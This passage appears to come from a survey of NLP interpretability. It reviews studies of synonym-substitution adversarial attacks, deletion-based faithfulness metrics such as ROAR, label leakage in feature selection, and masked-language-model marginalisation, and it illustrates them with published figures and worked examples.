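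Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, studied why automatic filters let bad substitutions through. PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from the WordNet dictionary, doesn't account for which sense of a word the sentence uses, so it can replace "recommend" in a film review with "urge". Only 20.2% of its 26,600 swaps in news articles matched the original sense. Sentence encoders don't catch such mistakes because they give sentences with antonyms about the same similarity scores as sentences with synonyms.

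Raising the word-similarity threshold creates a different problem, since a word's closest neighbours are often its own inflections. Chiang and Lee found that TFAdjusted often makes ungrammatical changes to verb endings. Morris and colleagues report that no TFAdjusted example added a grammatical error, but they measured this with LanguageTool, which they had also used to filter the examples. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 correct texts, LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors per text.

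### Changed labels and unnatural wording in nine attacks

A larger study by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, measured validity and naturalness separately. Validity is the share of texts to which people give the original label, and naturalness is whether people think a human wrote the text. In the study, 378 participants judged short reviews of films and services, some altered by one of nine attacks. They gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the unaltered ones. They thought a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the others.

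| Text | Given the original label | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |

The two faults don't always occur together. TextFooler's texts often look altered, but people usually still give them the original label. BAE, which takes its substitutes from a language model, produces less suspicious text but changes the perceived label much more often. A check for naturalness alone would favour BAE, even though people agreed with the original labels of its texts little more often than chance. Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled texts with small and large numbers of changes equally, so the attacks' usual output may be better or worse than in this sample.

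Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, reach a much harsher conclusion, that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve the meaning. They showed crowdworkers individual swaps and counted a swap as valid if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree") out of 7. About 24% of TextFooler's swaps passed when shown in context. They counted an attack as valid only if every swap in it was valid. If a fraction $p$ of swaps is valid and an attack makes $i$ independent swaps, the chance that all are valid is $p^i$. With $p = 0.24$, this is 24% for one swap and 1.4% for three. Averaging over the number of swaps TextFooler made in each attack gives about 4% valid attacks.

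These results are compatible, because a review can lose part of its meaning and still be positive. If "superb" becomes "decent", the label is still correct, but the evidence for it is weaker, and a good classifier should become less confident. The 85.9% figure is more relevant to training, where TextFooler's examples need correct labels. Hauser and colleagues' stricter standard is closer to what an explanation needs, since the explanation is meant to show that the model reacted to a difference that doesn't matter.

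### Training on the altered texts

Morris and colleagues also tested whether better adversarial examples make better training data. They ran both attacks on the 9,595 MR training sentences. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted only 825. They added each set to a separate copy of the training data, giving each example the label of its original sentence, and trained BERT on each copy for ten passes with five random seeds.

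Training on TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary test sentences, while training on TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. Neither set made BERT significantly more resistant to the two attacks, although Jin and colleagues had reported that training on TextFooler's examples helped. Morris and colleagues found large differences between random seeds and suggest that the earlier result may have come from a single training run.

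The comparison can't show that the quality of the adversarial examples caused the difference in accuracy, because their quantity also changed. TextFooler's examples made up 43% of the combined training set and TFAdjusted's made up 8%.

Wrong labels are one possible cause. But if Dyrmishi and colleagues' rates applied to these examples, people would reject the label about three percentage points more often than for unaltered text, which is only around 210 of the 7,382 examples. The true number could be higher, since MR sentences are short and one bad swap can change the judgement.

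Odd wording, the other obvious candidate, probably isn't enough on its own to cause the harm. TFAdjusted's examples often contain wrong verb forms too, and they did no harm, at least in small numbers. Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on far more odd text, adding a copy of every training batch with up to 40% of the words in each text replaced by loose synonyms. Accuracy on unaltered text barely changed, going from 94.6% to 94.8% on news and from 97.3% to 97.1% on Yelp. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 52.4% on news and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp. These datasets are much larger than MR, which may have made the classifiers less sensitive to bad examples.

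A combination of the two faults seems more likely to me than either alone to have done the damage, but that needs a reason.

TextFooler's search can introduce a spurious correlation because it keeps the words that push the model towards the wrong label, whereas Hauser and colleagues chose their synonyms at random. In one MR sentence, TextFooler changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals", and the label stayed positive. Training on many such sentences would link negative-sounding words with positive labels and vice versa. This could weaken a spurious correlation that the model had learned for a neutral word like "films", but it would add one for "terribly".

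Morris and colleagues didn't count words by label in the added examples, so this remains a hypothesis. A fairer experiment would use the same number of examples from each attack, based on the same original sentences. Training once with the original labels and once with labels from human readers would show the effect of wrong labels, and training on a copy with corrected grammar would show the effect of odd wording.

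### Substitution attacks in the era of large language models

Recent attacks still have both faults. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested attacks on language models that review scientific papers, and its published examples show two attacks altering the same sentence. TextFooler replaces "model" with "paragon", which is odd but understandable, while BERT-Attack replaces "implicit" with "explicit", which reads naturally but reverses the meaning.

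*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduced an attack that needs only the model's predicted label and relatively few queries. Ten volunteers labelled reviews altered by this attack and by four older attacks. On the short MR reviews, they chose the original label for 70.4% of the texts altered by the new attack, the highest share of the five, and the lowest share was 62.8%. On the much longer IMDB reviews, they chose it for 90.6% of the texts altered by the new attack. The paper doesn't report the volunteers' accuracy on unaltered reviews, but GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original MR reviews correctly and only 61% to 66% of the altered ones.

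Guo and colleagues also attacked a GPT-4o model directly and changed its prediction on 71.7% of MR reviews. Even LBA had to change about 20% of the words to do so. Without human labels for the altered reviews, we can't tell how many of the changed predictions were mistakes.

A language model can also write the whole adversarial text. *Q-FAKER* (2025) does this without querying the target model, and reports that four human raters found its sentences natural and close to the original meaning. But as with the invented reviews containing "not", raters can't detect an added correlation by judging sentences one at a time.

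### Searching for contradictory explanations

An attack can also target the explanation instead of the prediction. *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues, 2022) looked for small edits that left RoBERTa's prediction unchanged but shifted the scores from an attribution method. Misspellings caused a large shift in 86% of film-review sentences, and synonyms in 67%. But the misspelling attack altered the highest-scoring word itself, and if the model no longer recognised that word, a faithful explanation should change.

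In *Make Up Your Mind!*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) studied a model that explains its inference decisions in sentences. They looked for pairs of inputs that share a premise but for which the model gives contradictory explanations. For a premise about a man snowboarding, the model explained one answer with "Snowboarding is done outside" and another with "Snowboarding is not done outside".

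To find such pairs, they trained a second model to generate a hypothesis from a premise and an explanation. They took an explanation the original model had given and wrote contradictory versions, by removing "not" or by putting its key words into a template for a different label. The second model generated a hypothesis for each version. They then gave each hypothesis to the original model and checked whether its new explanation exactly matched one of the contradictory versions.

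The new hypothesis only has to be a realistic input. It doesn't have to mean the same as the old one, so a changed label isn't a problem. From 9,824 test examples, the search found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 of them by hand and judged 82 of the generated hypotheses realistic, which suggests about 443 valid pairs. Most of the other 18 repeated a word, as in "A kid is riding a helmet with a helmet on training."

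The valid pairs are good evidence of a fault, because a realistic question shouldn't make the model contradict itself about whether snowboarding happens outdoors. The fault could be in the model's reasoning about one of the inputs, or one of the explanations may not describe its reasoning. The pairs also don't show how often users would encounter contradictions, and the researchers found none when they read samples of the model's ordinary explanations. The model was a small recurrent network, so the rate is weak evidence about current language models.

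### Separating a model's weakness from a faulty edit

The most important check is to have people label the altered text without seeing the original. If they choose the model's new label, the edit changed the meaning and the model's new label is correct. The sample should include unaltered texts, because people sometimes disagree with the original labels even when the text hasn't been changed, as participants did in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study.

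A second group should see both versions with the changed words highlighted and say whether the meaning is the same. The wording of the question matters because, as Morris and colleagues warn, people tend to call two passages "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

If a substitution preserves the meaning but makes the text unnatural, a researcher can correct the grammar or choose a more natural synonym and run the model again. If the prediction is still wrong, the model has a weakness on ordinary English. If the prediction is now correct, the model was probably reacting to out-of-distribution text. That reaction may still matter to a developer who expects deliberate attacks, but it doesn't explain how the model handles normal reviews.

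Automatic checks can discard obvious failures, but they can't replace these tests. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants thought that 40.6% of altered texts contained new grammatical errors, while LanguageTool found errors in 17.7%. The evidence on language models as judges is mixed. *Evaluate-and-Purify* (2025) reports that GPT-4's ratings of altered code were consistent with human ratings, but in *YESciEval* (2025), the small model Llama 8B scored deliberately damaged scientific answers too favourably.

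## Deleting important words and the two problems it creates

TextFooler first deletes each word in turn and measures how much the model's score falls. Researchers use much the same measurement to judge attribution methods. If a method has found the words the model relied on, deleting them should lower the model's confidence, and keeping only those words should leave it about as confident as before. The basic test does not train a model on the altered texts, so any harm comes through the evaluation.

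### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let $f(x)_{\hat y}$ be the probability that a model gives to its predicted label $\hat y$ for a text $x$, and let $e$ be the words that an explanation marks as important. The two usual scores are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus e)_{\hat y}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(e)_{\hat y}$$

where $x \setminus e$ is the text without the marked words. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency.

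Suppose a classifier gives "The plot drags but the acting is superb" an 80% probability of being positive, and the explanation is "superb". Without that word, the probability is 30%, so comprehensiveness is 0.50. With only that word, it is 98%, so sufficiency is −0.18. Sufficiency is negative because hiding "drags" made the model more confident, and by this measure a negative score counts as a very good explanation.

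### A text with gaps is an unfamiliar text

"The plot drags but the acting is" lacks its most positive word and stops mid-sentence. The missing word or the incomplete sentence could have caused the fall from 80% to 30%.

Unfamiliar input can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in a large collection of photographs. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on the blanked-out photographs reached 63.5%, so most of the useful information was still there, but the original classifier couldn't use it.

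Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument needs another step. For a given trained model, replacing the words did cause the fall in confidence, and a model familiar with the gaps would be a different model. They object because people expect importance scores to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike any in that data, the output also depends on accidents such as the model's random starting weights.

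They give the example of a BERT model trained to label single words as positive or negative. A word's importance is how much the predicted probability of "positive" falls when the word is replaced with the mask token, BERT's placeholder for a missing word. Every altered input is then just the mask token, which never appeared in the labelled data. If the model happens to give the mask token a 70% probability of being positive, a word that scores 95% has an importance of 0.25. If a model from another training run happens to give it 20%, a word with the same 95% score has an importance of 0.75.

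### Five ways to remove a word

Some ways of removing words disrupt models less than others. Hase and his co-authors trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on each of two datasets, SNLI and SST-2 (sentences from film reviews labelled for sentiment). They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) and measured accuracy.

| Method | What happens to the removed token | Accuracy on texts with gaps |
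|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | It stays in place, but the rest of the model ignores it | One of the two best |
| Mask token | The placeholder takes its place | One of the two best |
| Deletion | The remaining text closes up | Up to 4.7 points below the attention mask (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
| Zero vector | A row of zeros replaces the numbers that represent it | Up to 10.5 points below the mask token (BERT, SST-2) |
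| Marginalisation | A language model suggests likely replacements, and the classifier's predictions for them are combined | Often more than 10 points below the best |

Any removal loses some information, so a lower score alone doesn't show that the gaps themselves interfered with the model. But the first four methods removed tokens at the same rates, so the differences between them should come from how they filled the gaps.

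The comparison is unfair to marginalisation, the method that does the most to keep the text natural. For the other four methods, the researchers made ten versions of each text with different random gaps and took a majority vote. Even when half the tokens are missing from each version, the ten together contain nearly the whole text. Marginalisation was too slow for this, so they made only one version. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence about natural replacements.

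### Training the model on random gaps

The choice of filler mattered much less than whether the model had been trained on texts with tokens removed. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every text to the training data, with its original label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. For BERT on SNLI, this raised accuracy on texts with removed tokens by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the four removal methods they tried it with.

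Keeping the original label is appropriate even when a random gap removes "not" from "not good" and leaves "good" with a negative label. Because the gaps fall at random, such cases occur only as often as the data make them likely. The model therefore learns how often a text containing "good" is negative when the other words are hidden, which is the estimate the test needs.

The training also changed the explanations' scores. The SNLI results below are on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over explanations of several lengths. LIME estimates each word's importance from the model's outputs on many versions of the text with words removed. Integrated Gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to each word as the input changes from blank to the real text. Anchors searches for a few words that almost always keep the prediction the same when the other words change. Random search tries up to 1,000 random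 sets of words and keeps the best-scoring one, while local search starts from ten random sets and improves them by swapping words.

| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary model | Sufficiency, trained on gaps | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model | Comprehensiveness, trained on gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
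| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| Local search | −1.7 | 14.2 | 88.0 | 86.2 |

On sufficiency, Anchors beats LIME by eight points with the ordinary model but loses to it by four with the model trained on gaps, so the ranking of the two methods depends on how the model was trained. Random search also does suspiciously well on the ordinary model, finding small sets of words that leave the model slightly more confident than the whole text does. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make the scores easier to optimise, because more sets of words push the model's confidence to an extreme.

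That is probably part of it, but the second model may also work differently. A model trained on fragments learns to use whatever evidence is left, so deleting the words it relies on most should hurt it less even when the explanation identifies them correctly. On BoolQ, whose passages average about 120 words, random search's comprehensiveness fell from 55.8 to 31.6. Long passages often contain redundant evidence, and the scores can't be used to determine whether the model is making better use of that evidence or is just less disrupted by missing words.

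### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different solution, called ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"). They used images, but the procedure for text would be:

1. Train a classifier and use an attribution method to rank the words of every text in the training and test data.
2. Delete the top 10% of words from every text. Make further copies of the data with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% deleted.
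3. Train a new classifier from scratch on each altered training set and measure its accuracy on the matching test set.
4. Repeat the training several times, and do the same for words deleted at random.

The new classifier is trained on text with gaps throughout, so gaps are no longer unfamiliar inputs. A better attribution method should make the classifier's accuracy fall further.

Hooker and colleagues showed why retraining matters with an artificial dataset in which only four of the 16 features were useful. They removed the useless features first, which is the worst possible ranking of importance. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 useless features were gone.

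On photographs, Integrated Gradients and two other popular basic methods did worse than random selection. Deleting the pixels they ranked highest reduced the new classifiers' accuracy less than deleting random pixels did. Only certain methods that combine many noisy estimates clearly beat random selection.

ROAR can give a faithful explanation a poor score when a text contains redundant evidence. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful" and the original model used only "superb", a faithful explanation will mark only that word. The retrained classifier can learn to use "wonderful" instead, so its accuracy hardly falls. By the distinction Chen, Janizek and colleagues drew for Shapley values, ROAR is closer to being true to the data than true to the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports another bias, that ROAR scores depend on how blurry an attribution map is.

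### Gaps that give away the label

The retrained classifier can also learn from the gaps themselves. Suppose 200 reviews mention only when and where the writer saw a film. Half the writers liked it and half didn't, but nothing in the reviews shows which, so a classifier can do no better than chance. An explanation method with access to the labels then deletes the first word of each positive review and the last word of each negative one.

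| Label | Original review | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | I saw this film on Friday | ___ saw this film on Friday |
| Negative | We watched it at home | We watched it at ___ |

A classifier retrained on texts with deleted words can get every label right from the position of the gap. It will also do so on the test data, because the same method altered both the training and test texts. Deleting words has raised accuracy from 50% to 100%.

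No attribution method has this rule built in, but many compute separate scores for each label, so which words are deleted depends on the label being explained. Suppose "Superb cast, dreadful plot" occurs in both positive and negative reviews, and the method always explains the correct label. It deletes "superb" from the positive reviews and "dreadful" from the negative ones. The new classifier then sees "dreadful plot" only in positive reviews and "superb cast" only in negative ones. It learns a correlation that the deletions added, which is the opposite of what the words mean.

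In ROAR, such a correlation makes a good explanation look bad, because accuracy stays high after the real evidence is deleted. If researchers instead keep the marked words and delete the rest, the correlation inflates the score of a bad explanation. This may partly explain why three methods did worse than random deletion on the photographs, since random gaps can't depend on the label, but Hooker and colleagues didn't test for such a correlation.

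*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) pointed out this flaw in ROAR and gave an extreme example of a code. It used L2X, which trains a selector and a predictor together, as the rationale models in the beer experiments did. On images of handwritten digits, the selector showed the predictor a single pixel, and the predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel. In principle, one position is enough to encode the label whenever the input has at least as many positions as there are labels, and almost any review has enough words.

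A separate evaluator, EVAL-X, is meant to detect such codes. It is trained on inputs in which a coin flip decides whether to hide each feature, so which features are hidden is unrelated to the label and the evaluator can't learn a code from the gaps. Given only the one pixel L2X selected from each image, EVAL-X was 11.4% accurate, about the same as guessing among ten digits. That exact figure is not fully reliable, because this test also has the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Coin flips leave about half of the 784 pixels visible, so the evaluator would almost never have seen a lone pixel in training. Still, one pixel per image could not identify 96% of digits without a code.

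*Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) found that ordinary attribution methods can also pass on information in this way. On synthetic logic puzzles, the choice of which inputs to hide sometimes carried information about the hidden values. This was rare for several methods on simple puzzles but happened consistently on harder ones, where the answer depended on combinations of inputs.

### A formal test

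Label leakage is information about the label in the choice of words, beyond what the shown words themselves provide. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, define its absence as follows. Let $x_S$ be the words shown at positions $S$, and let $\zeta$ be the selector that chose those positions. There is no label leakage if, for every possible selection,

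$$p(y \mid x_S) = p(y \mid x_S,\ \zeta \text{ chose } S)$$

Learning which selector made the gaps must not change the probability of any label. This condition fails if a selector deletes first words only from positive reviews. "___ saw this film on Friday" has a 50% probability of being positive based on the text alone, but a 100% probability once we know how the selector works.

They define feature leakage in the same way for the hidden words. In one of their examples, adapted here to coins, two tosses each count as 0 or 1 and the label is their sum. A selector shows only the first coin if both are 1, only the second if they differ, and neither if both are 0. A reader can work out the label just from which coin is shown, if any, and can work out both tosses by also using the shown value, even though the selector shows fewer than one coin on average.

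Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector has neither kind of leakage exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the words that selection shows. This test is very strict. If an attribution method marks "decent" as the strongest word in a review, we can infer that the review doesn't also contain "superb" or "terrible". That counts as leakage because the method had to read the hidden words to rank them, but most readers would consider it a legitimate part of the explanation. A failed test therefore shows that the choice of words carries extra information, and someone still has to judge whether that information is misleading.

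### The hospital note without "denies"

Leakage can mislead people even if no model learns a code. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) describe a hypothetical discharge note that contains the phrase "pt denies chest pain" ("pt" means patient). Given the full note, the patient has a 55% chance of being readmitted to hospital. An attribution method explaining the label "readmitted" gives "denies" a low score because the word is evidence against that label. If the explanation therefore omits the word, the patient appears to have chest pain and an 80% chance of being readmitted.

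The sufficiency of this explanation would be $0.55 - 0.80 = -0.25$, an excellent score. Training the model on text with gaps doesn't solve this. On Evidence Inference, a dataset of medical trial reports, Hase and colleagues' local search reached a sufficiency of −20.8 with ordinary models and −20.3 with models trained on gaps. Both kinds of model were about 20 points more confident when given only the marked words than when given the full text. Some of the omitted text may have been irrelevant rather than contrary, but the score doesn't distinguish the two.

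The 2023 paper measured leakage in heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge notes. The researchers trained one evaluator per dataset on inputs with random parts removed, then showed it a growing share of the features that each attribution method ranked highest. On all three datasets, when the methods explained the correct label, the evaluator often gave that label a higher probability from part of the input than from all of it. Part of a note can't contain more evidence than the whole note, so either the selection leaked the label or the evaluator's estimates were wrong.

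Two other methods help to separate these explanations. They choose features that keep all the predicted probabilities close to those for the full input, without using the label. For the hospital note, they would choose words that keep the predicted risk near 55%, which favors including "denies". The 2023 paper proves that such methods can't beat the full input on average. They did beat it slightly on the retinal photographs and the notes, which shows that the evaluator was somewhat wrong. But they beat it by less than the methods that used the label did, so evaluator error probably doesn't explain all of the label-based methods' advantage.

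The obvious precaution is to explain the model's predicted label instead of the correct one. The explanation then can't contain information about the correct label that wasn't in the text, although it can still make the predicted label look too certain. With this precaution, the methods that match the full set of probabilities did best on the heart recordings and retinal photographs, but not on text. For the discharge notes, LIME's average log-likelihood was −0.614 and the better of the two new methods scored −0.618, a difference well within the margin of error. Always answering 50% would have scored −0.693, so the evaluator extracted little useful information from the notes with either method.

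An evaluator trained on text with random gaps can also give high scores to an explanation that has nothing to do with the model's reasoning. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) tested EVAL-X on film reviews, using explanations made of words statistically typical of the model's predicted label. These words were real evidence about the reviews, but they were chosen without any other information about the model, including whether it used them. For explanations of 10 to 100 tokens, EVAL-X's accuracy stayed within 10% of its accuracy on full reviews.

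This also helps explain a result from Oosterhuis and colleagues. They built a toy problem with ten binary features and computed the label by multiplying the features in five pairs, adding the products and squaring the sum. Because they knew all 1,024 possible inputs, they could closely estimate the lowest error any method could achieve without leakage for a given number of shown features. Four existing methods had lower error than this estimate. One of them, TabNet, predicted every label perfectly while showing only two features, which aren't enough to determine the label.

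REAL-X also did better than should have been possible, even though Jethani and colleagues had designed it in 2021 to prevent codes by training its predictor on inputs with random gaps. This is probably because its selector still reads the whole input, so it can pick features that lead the predictor to the right answer and hide those that would mislead it, much as the explanation of the hospital note hid "denies". The toy problem was meant to make leakage visible, and the methods were tested on their training inputs, so the results don't show how much the methods leak on ordinary text.

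### Random or explanation-guided gaps, and what each remedy costs

Gaps placed at random during training can't encode the label, but they rarely resemble the gaps in the test. If three words in a 20-word review express its opinion, deleting three words at random has a 1 in 1,140 chance of removing exactly those three. Hase and colleagues delete at least half of each training text, which often removes all the opinion words but also most of the others, whereas comprehensiveness removes at most half.

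Gaps chosen by the explanation method match the test exactly, but they can depend on the label, which brings back the weakness of ROAR. Hase and colleagues also estimate that producing real explanations throughout training could require up to 1,000 times as much computation, and the explanations would keep changing as the model learned. When the researchers used real explanations only in the last pass through the data, the scores sometimes resembled those of ordinary models, which suggests that the short exposure hadn't made the model much more robust. On this evidence, random gaps are better for training.

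Even so, training on text with random gaps changes the model. Accuracy on intact text fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets and by about 1.5 points in the worst case, which many developers would accept. But the resulting explanations describe the retrained model, so they don't show why the original model rejected a loan application last month. And someone who can only use a large language model through a company's website can't retrain it.

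ROAR does not change the original model, but it requires far more computation. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 methods by creating 540 altered datasets and training five classifiers on each, for a total of 2,700 classifiers. ROAR also evaluates an attribution method over a whole dataset, so it can't be used to check whether a particular explanation is right.

A separate evaluator such as EVAL-X needs to be trained only once, but it estimates only how well the marked words predict the label. Hase and colleagues object that this may not reflect how the original model used those words.

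Oosterhuis and colleagues' remedy, SUWR, rules out both kinds of leakage by revealing features in steps, using only the features already revealed to choose the next. It predicted well in their experiments on synthetic data and images. But every step requires another run of the selector, and SUWR has to make its first choice without seeing any features. In a film review, it would have to choose its first word position before reading anything, so it couldn't go straight to "superb".

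A simpler check can test whether the positions of the deleted words carry information about the label. A researcher can hide every remaining word, train a small classifier on the positions of the gaps, and see whether it does better than guessing on new texts. If it does, the cause may be harmless. For example, unhappy reviewers may tend to save their verdict for the last sentence. Repeating the check with the labels hidden from the attribution method would help to distinguish such causes from leakage. Neither version would detect that deleting a word such as "denies" had changed the meaning of a text.

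## Replacing words with a masked language model

An explanation method can replace a word with another likely word instead of leaving a gap. BERT is well suited to this because it is a masked language model, meaning it was trained to predict hidden words in ordinary text from the words on both sides. For "The acting is ___", it gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) and *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) proposed using these probabilities to measure how much a word matters to a classifier.

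Kim and colleagues wanted to avoid broken text, as did Harbecke and Alt. In Kim and colleagues' example, a classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 97.9% probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with BERT's meaningless padding token lowered this to 89.0%, which made the comma seem to matter. Harbecke and Alt imagine a classifier that treats all ungrammatical text as negative. Deleting almost any word from "It's a masterpiece" would then lower the positive score, while deleting words from a negative sentence would change nothing.

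### Averaging over the likely words

Input marginalisation, as Kim and colleagues call their method, hides one word, asks BERT for likely replacements and runs the classifier on the sentence with each of them. It then averages the classifier's outputs, giving more weight to likelier words. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's probability for the label, $x_{-i}$ the text without word $i$, and $p(w \mid x_{-i})$ the probability that BERT gives to word $w$ in the gap. The average is

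$$\bar f_i = \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{-i})\, f(x_{-i}, w)$$

Harbecke and Alt's importance score is $f(x) - \bar f_i$. Kim and colleagues first convert both probabilities to log-odds, $\log_2 \frac{p}{1-p}$, and then subtract.

The sum includes the original word, which is often BERT's first choice. If BERT gives the original word a probability $q$, and the classifier's average output for all the other words is $m$, then

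$$f(x) - \bar f_i = (1-q)\,\big(f(x) - m\big)$$

Suppose the classifier gives 0.95 with the original word and 0.10 with any alternative.

| BERT's probability for the original word | Average output | Difference in probability | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.270 | 0.680 | 5.68 |
| 0.98 | 0.933 | 0.017 | 0.45 |

The classifier depends on the word equally in both rows. The word's importance is almost zero in the second row only because BERT could predict it.

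In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) give an example of an inference pair in which the premise describes people preparing hot air balloons and the hypothesis describes people preparing cars. BERT gives the hidden word "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so its importance comes out near zero however much the classifier relies on it. On film-review sentences, BERT's first choice was the original word 49% of the time, with an average probability of 0.82. On longer question-answering texts, the share rose to 65%. Pham and colleagues infer that the importance of words BERT guesses correctly has a ceiling of about 0.19. This ceiling applies only when importance is measured as a difference in probability. In log-odds, a very confident classifier can still produce a large score when BERT gives the original word a probability of 0.81.

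A score of zero for "hot" is appropriate for some purposes. Harbecke and Alt interpret their score as the information a word adds for the model, given its context, and "hot" adds almost none before "air balloons". This interpretation is close to the observational answer in the dispute over Shapley values. But the score will mislead a developer who wants to know whether the classifier reacts to "hot", because the factor $(1-q)$ comes entirely from the language model.

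The replacements can also make a word look more important than it is. Harbecke and Alt tested the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which RoBERTa correctly labelled negative. The probability of a negative label stayed at about 1 when "cold" replaced "forced", but fell to 0.00014 when "beautiful" replaced it. They count it as an advantage over deletion that only their method gave "forced" a high importance. But some of that importance comes from "beautiful", a new opinion that the language model put into the review.

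Changing the language model can change the explanation of a fixed classifier. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews before using it to fill gaps, the importance of "film" in one sentence fell from 0.256 to 0.007. They consider this more reasonable because "film" carries no sentiment, and they expect better language models to give better explanations. However, some classifiers do react to neutral words, like the one that changed its prediction for "films". The more confidently a language model predicts such words, the harder it will be to see this fault in the explanation.

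### Why the method wins its own test

Kim and colleagues evaluated their scores with a variant of the deletion test. They replaced the most important words one at a time with words sampled from BERT, up to 20% of the text, and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's confidence. A lower area is better because it means confidence fell quickly. On SST-2, input marginalisation scored 0.497, compared with 0.528 for explanations that used the padding token and 0.517 for those that used BERT's unknown-word token.

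Pham and colleagues compared replacing a word with leaving it out, a baseline missing from the earlier work. They ran six tests in all, though not every test on every dataset. Their classifiers were BERT models trained on SST-2, on e-SNLI (SNLI with human highlights) and on MultiRC, where the model judges answers to questions about a paragraph. They ran the area test in two ways, by deleting words and by replacing them with BERT's most likely substitute.

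| Dataset and test | Input marginalisation | Leaving the word out |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, words deleted | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| SST-2, words replaced by BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| e-SNLI, words deleted | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| e-SNLI, words replaced by BERT | 0.282 | 0.333 |

On both datasets, input marginalisation came last of four methods when the test deleted words and first when it replaced them. Using RoBERTa to choose the replacements on SST-2 gave the same reversal.

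The baseline computes a word's importance by deleting it and measuring the fall in confidence. A test that deletes one word and measures the fall repeats this calculation, so no other method can choose a better word. When the test deletes several words, the match is no longer exact, but the baseline still has an advantage. Input marginalisation has a similar advantage when the test uses BERT to replace the deleted words. If BERT puts the original word back, the text doesn't change, so confidence can't fall. Input marginalisation gives predictable words low scores, so it seldom selects them for replacement.

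An invented example with two words from a positive review shows how the ranking can reverse. The classifier's output is 0.95 before any word is removed, and the table gives its output after removing one word.

| Word removed | Deleted | Replaced by BERT |
|---|---|---|
| "stepping" (in "stepping stone") | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| "good" | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Leaving words out ranks "stepping" as the most important word, while replacing them ranks "good" first. The first explanation scores better, by 0.55 to 0.65, when the test deletes the top word, and the second scores better, by 0.60 to 0.95, when the test replaces it. The classifier is the same throughout, so neither result shows which explanation describes it better.

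Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, independently found the same bias. They compared leaving words out, input marginalisation and HEDGE, a method that scores a span by padding the other words. They summarised the fall in confidence in two ways. On both measures, leaving words out came first when the test deleted words, and input marginalisation came first when the test replaced them. HEDGE came last in all four comparisons, but it came first when they wrote a test that padded the unimportant words.

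Pham and colleagues argue that comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same bias in principle, since they also depend on how the tester removes words. A new explanation method can therefore score higher than older ones just because its developers tested it with their own way of removing words, even if they chose the test in good faith.

### Retraining, human highlights and random weights

The other four tests don't simply repeat either method's calculation. Two are versions of ROAR, the retraining test. One deletes the top-ranked words, and the other replaces them using BERT. The figures are the average accuracy of five new classifiers on SST-2, and lower is better.

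| Words chosen by | 10% deleted | 20% deleted | 30% deleted | 10% replaced | 20% replaced | 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the word out | 74.6 | 68.9 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 72.0 | 67.6 |
| Input marginalisation | 76.2 | 70.1 | 66.5 | 77.4 | 71.6 | 67.7 |
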